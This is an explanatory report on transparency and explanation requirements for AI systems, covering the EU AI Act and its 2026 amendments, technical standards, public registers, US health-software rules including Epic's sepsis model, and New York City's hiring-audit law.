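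The argument that the act does not require every high-risk system to explain its outputs rests on the words "where applicable". If every system had to do so, the instructions would always have to describe how, and the qualification would be pointless. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues argued that the draft act neither required explainability techniques, whose technical limits they described, nor banned black-box systems.

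The second reading is probably right, since legislators who wanted to keep opaque models out of hiring could have banned them. But the design duty must still require something of developers. A developer would struggle to show that customers can interpret a score if they can't tell what it measures or when to distrust it.

Employers also can't be sure that the developer's instructions will contain what they need to explain a refusal. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in one section of the act, such as the deployer's duty to monitor the system. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside that section.

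### The technical file and the logs

Regulators get a much fuller account. Article 11 requires the developer to compile a technical file before selling the system. Annex IV lists the file's contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, where the training data came from, and signed and dated test reports. The developer must also state what the system optimises for. For a match score, this should show whether "success" means doing the job well or getting picked by earlier recruiters.

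A regulator may never read the file, though. Of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer. The developer of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance and keeps the file in case an authority asks for it. The original act already let small and medium-sized companies complete a simplified form, and the amendments extend this option to companies in the next size category. The Commission still has to design the form, which will determine how much detail regulators lose.

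Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain these documents if they need them for their work. They must now request them from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, which must get them from the developer or deployer if necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article doesn't specify which events most systems must record, but it sets a minimum list for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. That list includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

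A hiring tool could therefore log every score without recording which files a recruiter opened. In the earlier example of 400 applicants, an investigator could confirm that the software ranked the applicant 212th, but not that the recruiter stopped at 40. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so if an applicant complains after a year, the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs.

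### Impact assessments and the EU database

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They must describe how they will use it and how often, which groups it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. They then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

The duty to assess a system covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so a city council would have to assess a hiring tool that PayPal could use without an assessment.

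Many of these deployers must already write a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The amendments let them refer to it or copy parts of it, and the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, must produce a questionnaire to simplify the work. This avoids duplication, but an assessment of how a council handles personal data may not cover, for example, what happens to people ranked last.

Developers must register a system in a public database before selling it for a use listed in Annex III. The entry must include the system's purpose, a concise description of its inputs and operating logic, and usually its instructions for use. A rejected job applicant could then read the same instructions as the recruiter, but only if she knew which product the employer had used. The database doesn't show which products private employers use, because only public authorities have to register their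 use of a system. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

Developers can also decide that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The system is then exempt from the high-risk rules, although the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The developer must still register the system, and the original act required the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The European Union removed that requirement in July 2026, along with the requirement to list the countries where the system is on sale. It called this a better balance, since authorities can still request the developer's full assessment. But the public entry will now name only the condition that the developer relies on, so a journalist who doubts an exemption won't be able to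 read the reasoning there.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. The Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, dates Parliament's position to June 16, the Council's decision to June 29 and the signed regulation to July 8. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the date of adoption as May 29, which does not match the Official Journal.

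The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For these products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may then limit duties, including those in Articles 11 to 13. The article on registration was not postponed, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was postponed.

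Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. The act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if its developer first sold that type and model before that date. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new employers for years without writing the instructions or adding the logs. Article 111, which contains the exemption, has no test for whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

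In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they only postpone those demands. That is fair for Articles 12 and 13, because their wording has not changed. But the delay has a lasting effect on affected people. The original act already exempted systems that were on the market before August 2026, and moving that date to December 2027 also exempts new hiring tools released in the 16 months between.

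### What a harmonised standard does

Article 13 does not specify how a developer should measure accuracy or how much detail the instructions need. Technical standards are meant to settle such questions. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a developer that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". This means regulators must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. Developers can ignore the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

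The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament briefing. In October 2025 they decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if national members had already supported it in a consultation called the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will then have to wait for the next version. A developer could therefore gain legal protection by following a standard that still has known faults.

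So far there is one harmonised standard, EN 18286. It took legal effect on October 14, 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a developer uses to keep its systems compliant, and applies to every sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Following it would not tell a developer what to put in the instructions for a recruiter.

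The standards that would help with that are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists the logging, transparency and human oversight parts of the draft standard prEN 18229 as still under development in July. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the logging part had reached the enquiry stage by June and that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at its final draft. In October everything except EN 18286 was still in development. The transparency part could largely decide the argument over Article 13 in practice, because few developers would build an explainable model if a standard gave them legal protection for writing a good manual.

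Outsiders have few ways to follow this work. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft on logging from €90.50. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, says a complainant met Commission officials in January 2025 to ask which transparency rules bind CEN and CENELEC and how varied the committee experts' backgrounds are. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on November 27, 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

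### What existing technical standards contain

Developers who don't want to wait can use several published documents, although none gives a presumption of conformity. IEEE 7001-2021, from an international association of engineers, is the easiest to apply as a test. It defines transparency as honest information, relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that its audience can understand. It grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for each audience, including users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators, so a system can score well for certifiers and badly for users. The table applies the scale for users to a recruiter who is shown a match score.

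| Level | What the user gets | What a recruiter would get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A bare score |
| 1 | General principles and example scenarios | A guide with sample résumés and their scores |
| 2 | Interactive training | Practice files that show how scores respond to changes |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | An answer to "Why did she get a 2?" |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | An answer to "What would she get with a relevant degree?" |
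| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user and the context | An unprompted warning that the system has seen few careers like hers |

If Article 13 requires only good instructions, a developer could probably comply at about Level 1, but if it requires an explainable system, the developer would need something like Level 3. IEEE 7001 does not require a particular level. A customer can specify one in a contract, or an assessor can use the scale to grade an existing product.

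Explanations at a higher level are not necessarily more truthful. A system that instantly answers every "why" question reaches Level 3 for the kind of explanation it offers, but someone still has to check whether its answers match what the model computed.

NIST IR 8312, a 2021 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes four principles for explainable AI. Under three of them, a system should give reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The report calls the third of these "explanation accuracy" and distinguishes it from the accuracy of the decision. A system can have either one without the other. For example, a match score could predict job performance well but come with a false explanation.

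The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. A hiring tool that followed this principle would return no score for a résumé unlike any in its training data. But NIST's principles are voluntary, and the report sets no pass mark for any of them.

ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard published in 2025, sorts the information that people might need about an AI system into four layers: the context of use, the system, the model and the datasets. An employer buying software could use it as a checklist to notice, for example, that a supplier had described its model in detail but left out where the data came from. The standard gives disclosures a common vocabulary but does not specify which items each audience should receive.

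ISO/IEC TS 6254, also from 2025, describes methods of explaining models and matches them to the aims of different groups, from developers to end users, over a system's life. It is a technical specification, which standards bodies use when a subject is still developing. It can help an engineer choose a method, but following it does not prove that the resulting explanation is correct.

### Public registers in the UK and Canada

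Some governments publish records of their own systems. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies complete and post on a government website. A record starts with a short plain-language summary. It then covers who is responsible for the tool, why the public body chose it, how it affects decisions, what part humans play, what data it uses and what risks the body found. The template is for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly.

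The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than legislation. By January 2025 the website had only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which warned that slow progress could damage public trust. The National Audit Office found that 32 of the 87 government bodies in its 2023 survey were already using AI. Some of those uses would fall outside the standard, so the two figures don't show how many records were missing. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted in November 2024 that the public sector had not taken the need for transparency seriously enough.

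In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal test had found statistically significant differences in outcomes between groups in a system that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in requests for welfare advances. The public learned of this through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, rather than from the register. The department replied that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, because a human made the final decision. That reasoning holds only if officials reliably notice when the system has flagged the wrong person.

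Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, ties a federal department's duties to risk. Before using a system that makes or supports an administrative decision, the department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from Level I for decisions with little effect that are easily reversed to Level IV for very serious and irreversible ones. Requirements for explanation, outside review and training increase with the level. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

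A system's level depends on its risk score, and Level III covers scores above 50% and up to 75% of the possible points. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, such as consultation and data checks, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the risk score. With this deduction, a system that scored 58% would fall below 50% and into Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. The deduction rewards careful preparation, but it also means that departments can avoid mandatory human review partly on the basis of their own answers about themselves.

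Researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario counted about 300 uses of AI and automation across the Canadian government in 2024, when departments had published only about 20 impact assessments. Much of the difference may be legitimate, because the directive covers only administrative decisions and exempts systems from before April 2020 unless departments change them. In November 2025 the government published an early version of a broader register, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register makes more of the government's AI visible because it includes tools that never needed an assessment, but its entries are far less detailed than impact assessments.

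## What do the rules require in health care, and is validation enough?

In the late 2010s, hundreds of American hospitals used a model built by Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, to give early warning of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Every 15 minutes the model calculated a score from the data in a patient's record, and the software alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. The hospitals had little evidence of how well the model worked.

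### What outside validation found

Epic had trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its documentation for customers reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measures discrimination, which in statistics means how well a score separates people with a condition from people without it. A coin toss gets 0.5, and perfect separation gets 1. Epic kept the formula secret, and no independent team had published a test of the model at another hospital.

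Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model's area under the curve was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified just 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, roughly one for every 38 stays with an alert.

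Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital first. Tuning the threshold would not have fixed the model, because a different threshold only reduces missed cases by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

The model was opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. It was a penalised logistic regression, which is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, so a doctor who had the weights could have redone the calculation. But she could not have learned from the weights that the model would miss two thirds of cases. Somebody had to compare the scores with what happened to the patients to find that out.

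The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version relied less on whether clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Wong's figures therefore apply to the old version.

### The 31 source attributes

Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required a kind of label for such tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

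The rule's text, at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), appears in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024). It lists 31 "source attributes" of a predictive tool, which are facts about the tool and not reasons for any particular output. They include:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what its output means, which patients it is for, and whether it should inform or replace a clinician's judgment
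- known risks, and situations in which nobody should use it
- how the developer chose the training data, and whether the tool uses characteristics such as race, sex or date of birth
- how valid and fair its outputs were in tests, on data from the original source and from elsewhere
- how the developer monitors and updates it

The developer must also analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool it supplies. For other companies' tools, the software must provide the fields, but the record developer doesn't have to fill them in, as ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains.

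The software must show the attributes in plain language to "a limited set of identified users". Patients get no right to see them. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

A developer can mark some fields as unavailable, including external validation, the tool's effect on patients' outcomes, and its validity on local data. Wong's findings would have belonged in these fields. An entry of "unavailable" would still have helped a hospital considering the sepsis model in 2018, by showing that Epic had no outside test to report.

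### HTI-5 removes the label

ONC has adopted its proposal to abolish these requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. HTI-1 applies until then.

The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 that ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing. But it keeps the proposed cuts affecting predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, manage the risks of their tools or keep either up to date.

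Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments on the label opposed its removal. Some commenters pointed out that its real readers are the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety.

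The commenters have the stronger argument. A committee might read the label once, before the hospital starts using a tool, so low readership at the bedside is weak evidence about whether the label is useful. ONC may have contributed to the confusion by promoting the label to clinicians.

Relying on the other two rules for safety is also a poor substitute for the label. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting discrimination. The label made those inputs easy to find. The rule doesn't require hospitals to check whether the tool works, and the FDA doesn't regulate all of this software.

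Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts and test tools themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in 2023 survey data, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. A large teaching hospital has the statisticians and bargaining power to do this, but a small rural one may have neither.

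### Explainable software can escape FDA review

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that meets all these conditions needs no FDA authorisation, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls it "non-device" decision support.

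The FDA's latest guidance, issued on January 29, 2026, replaced a version issued on January 6. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that, to pass the independent-review test, developers disclose the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Much of this overlaps with the source attributes.

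Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. Under the guidance, the FDA won't enforce its requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation if it meets the other conditions, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes.

The FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. It used to treat time-critical software as failing the condition that software support a professional's decision. It now considers urgency mostly under the condition on independent review, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry may be unable to check the basis for a recommendation. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not said when a decision becomes time-critical.

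A sepsis alert would probably need authorisation under this approach, since a nurse may have only minutes to respond. The FDA's 2022 guidance named sepsis alerts as an example of regulated software. Yet many hospitals adopted Epic's original model without FDA review, and the agency authorised its first AI sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, only in April 2024.

Under the independent-review test, software must be explainable to avoid regulation. Suppose one company sells a points-based score for choosing the dose of a blood thinner and displays every input and weight. Another sells a neural network that chooses doses more accurately but that nobody can follow. The first company may be able to start selling without showing the FDA anything, while the second would probably have to submit evidence that its product is safe and effective.

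This makes some sense, because a doctor who can check a recommendation is a safeguard. But the statutory test is whether the software is intended to enable that check, and a doctor with 30 patients may never do it. A developer could also attach a post hoc explanation to an opaque model and argue that doctors can now review its basis. If the explanation were unfaithful to the model, they would be reviewing the wrong calculation. No federal reviewer would have checked whether the exempt software works, and from December 28 it will not need a federal label either.

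### Diagnosis and triage under the AI Act

The EU has no such exemption for software that a doctor can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, and devices in these classes need an outside assessment. The AI Act classifies AI medical devices that need this assessment as high-risk. Most diagnostic AI is therefore high-risk, whether its model is readable or opaque, but the duties for these high-risk systems don't start until August 2028.

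This route does not give patients the right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Two of those uses concern access to care. In one, public authorities, or others acting for them, use AI to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. The other is emergency triage, which covers sorting calls and deciding which patients staff should see first.

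Suppose triage software in an emergency department puts a man with chest pain at the back of the queue. If the delay significantly affects him, he has a right under Article 86 to ask the hospital what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. If a diagnostic system misses a woman's cancer, she has no such right, although her harm may be greater. She could argue under the GDPR that her doctor relied so heavily on the system's output that the system in effect made the decision, but she would probably fail if the doctor had also examined the scan.

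### The case for validation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demanding explanations holds AI to a standard medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Plausible theories have also led doctors to treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks reliable evidence of a system's accuracy matters more than an account of how it works, as long as people use the system only for tasks on which it has been validated.

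Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam add a technical objection in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argue that current methods cannot reliably explain an individual output. One of their examples is a heat map on a chest X-ray, which shows the area that most influenced a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. The map doesn't show what in that area mattered, so a doctor who sees a cloudy patch there may assume that the model relied on it. They accept that explanations can help developers audit a model, but they want its use on patients to depend on thorough validation rather than explanation.

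The sepsis model supports their position in another way. It produced no alert for the 1,709 cases it missed, so nothing prompted clinicians to ask for an explanation. Only a study that followed all the patients could find those cases.

### Changing patients, consent and the individual case

Validation shows how a system performs on the patients it was tested on, but a hospital's patients change. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Michigan's own hospital had to switch off the sepsis model in April 2020 because the arrival of Covid-19 patients had set off spurious alerts. An explanation might have helped staff understand the alerts, but they could notice the problem by counting the alerts. This objection is mostly a reason to keep validating a system after the hospital starts using it.

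A model for predicting pneumonia deaths is a harder case for London. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes how it learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. Testing the model on more records from similar hospitals would not have exposed the fault, since the same pattern would have made its predictions look accurate. Researchers found it because they could read the rule. A trial in which the model decided who went home might also have found it, but only by putting patients at risk.

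Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centred Decision-Making* (2021) that a doctor who can't understand a recommendation can't help the patient make an informed choice about it. But patients agree to take lithium without an explanation of how it works. Patients need to know a treatment's likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives, and validation can provide much of that information.

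Validation can't show patients whether the system's aim matches their own. Rosalind McDougall warned in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019) that systems that rank treatments can contain fixed and hidden value judgments. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects should know whether the ranking counts only survival. The developer can disclose this once for all patients, without explaining individual outputs.

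The case for explanation is strongest when a doctor is treating an individual patient. A model that is right 90% of the time may be wrong about a particular patient, perhaps because she takes a drug that slows her heart and hides a warning sign. Accuracy figures for patients like her would help, but no study has a subgroup for every combination of illnesses. Her doctor would want to know whether the model had taken the drug into account. A reliable list of the model's inputs could show whether they included the drug, and would be much easier to provide than a faithful account of how the model weighed them. Experiments are needed to test whether fuller explanations help clinicians catch more errors.

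### How far the drug analogy goes

Results from one hospital carry over to another less safely for a predictive model than for a drug. Drugs affect different patients differently, but a lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital. A model's output depends on how local staff record symptoms, when they order tests and which patients they treat, and the developer can change the model with an update.

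Drugs normally face tougher tests as well. Before approving one, regulators usually want trials that compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. Wong's study measured whether scores matched diagnoses. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the alerts saved lives, because staff might have ignored them or already started treatment.

The analogy therefore supports using an unexplained model only if it has the kind of evidence that drugs have: a test of its effect on patients where possible, validation at the hospital that will use it, and monitoring afterwards. London's argument does not justify the US exemption, which lets a developer substitute reviewability for that evidence. It does not justify HTI-5 either, because the source attributes included external validation, performance on local data and effects on patients' outcomes, which a hospital following London's advice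 would need to know.

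## What do the rules require in hiring and employment?

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using some automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor has to compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races, but not whether the people it favours do the job well, so a tool that picked applicants at random would probably get an excellent result.

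### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, about job applicants or candidates for promotion.

The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined those words narrowly. The software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's. If a match score counted for 40% of a decision and an interview for 60%, the employer would need no audit.

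Early screening counts as an employment decision, so employers can't avoid the law by leaving the final choice to a human. But they can use unaudited software to search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. Only employers and employment agencies have duties under the law, although a developer can arrange an audit that its customers share.

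### How the impact ratio works

For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women:

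- men's selection rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5
- women's selection rate: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4
- women's impact ratio: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although anyone suing the employer for discrimination could use the ratio as evidence.

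If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The ratios must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. In the city's own example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and women have a ratio of 0.82 against men. But only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The combined categories show a gap that doesn't appear in the figures for sex, but they rest on very few people. The example has 12 Asian women, and if two more had scored above the median, their ratio would have been about 0.56.

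Using the median as the cutoff causes a further problem, because employers rarely read exactly the top half of a ranked list. Suppose half of the 400 applicants in the earlier example are women, and 100 men and 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the recruiter reads only the top 40 files, and those come from 30 men and 10 women, women would be a third as likely as men to have their files read, and the audit would not show this disparity.

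### What applicants receive

Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using such a tool. The notice must state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and a general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. Applicants can also find out what type of data the tool uses, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. They have no right to their score or to the reasons for a refusal.

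The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but New York City's rule doesn't require the employer to provide an alternative process. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, overstates this provision by calling it a right to "opt out".

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for these documents in late 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, they confirmed 14 reports and 12 notices.

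The roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one and have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It might never have heard of the law, might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, or might have posted the report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are in breach.

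The cause is that employers decide whether the law covers them. Two companies can use the same software to rank applicants for the same kind of job, but one needs an audit because it treats the ranking as its most important criterion, while the other doesn't because it gives the interview slightly more weight. This difference is internal, so applicants can't see it, and the law gives them no way to challenge a company's view of whether it's covered. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

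A small change would give investigators a claim to check instead of silence. Every large employer would have to state publicly whether it used scoring software and, if so, why it thought the law did not apply.

### What the published audits leave out

Employers also have a reason to publish only good results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a violation at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

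Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

Gerchick's team worried more about missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. The team calculated how much this could affect the results. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. If there were also 20 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate would be 33% (40 of 120) if all 20 were women the tool rejected, and 50% (60 of 120) if all 20 were women it advanced. With the men's rate still at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

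By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a test whose only output is a ratio.

Some audits contained almost no information about the employer that posted them. The rules let an auditor pool data from many employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. The rules also let auditors use invented "test data" if there isn't enough real data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats real people.

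### An agency outside its field

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints and received few. An applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her is unlikely to complain about a missing audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the right agency.

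The agency had been fairly open about its limits. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The city has technical experts in another office, but the agency did not consistently consult them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

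Enforcement may get tougher. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools, which could reveal how much they actually rely on scores. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) also requires the city to study how these tools affect employees.

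### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Other states have mostly avoided compulsory audits. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, and California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations under the state's employment discrimination law. These regulations are separate from the privacy rules on notice and appeal that take effect in January 2027.

| | Illinois | California's civil rights rules |
|---|---|---|
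| In force since | January 2026 | October 2025 |
| Discrimination | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups | Employers may not use automated systems that discriminate |
| Notice | Required, but the state postponed the rules on its content and timing in June 2026 | Not required |
| Bias testing | Not required | Not required, but a court can consider whether the employer tested the system, how well, and what it did about the results |
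| Records | No specific duty in the amendments | Employers must keep data from the system for four years |

An applicant gets more immediate information in Illinois once the rules exist. Someone who later sues may be better off in California, because the employer should still have the records. The EU's AI Act only requires logs to be kept for six months.

Connecticut will require notices starting in October 2027. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, they must include the tool's trade name and the sources of its data, so applicants there won't have to guess the product from a web address, as Kistler did. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators dropped that requirement.

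### Workers managed by software in the EU

The EU's strongest rules on software at work protect people who are already working. The 2024 Platform Work Directive covers digital labour platforms, such as companies that assign rides or deliveries through an app. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

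Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use, what kinds of data and main parameters those systems rely on, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that a system took "or supported", whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

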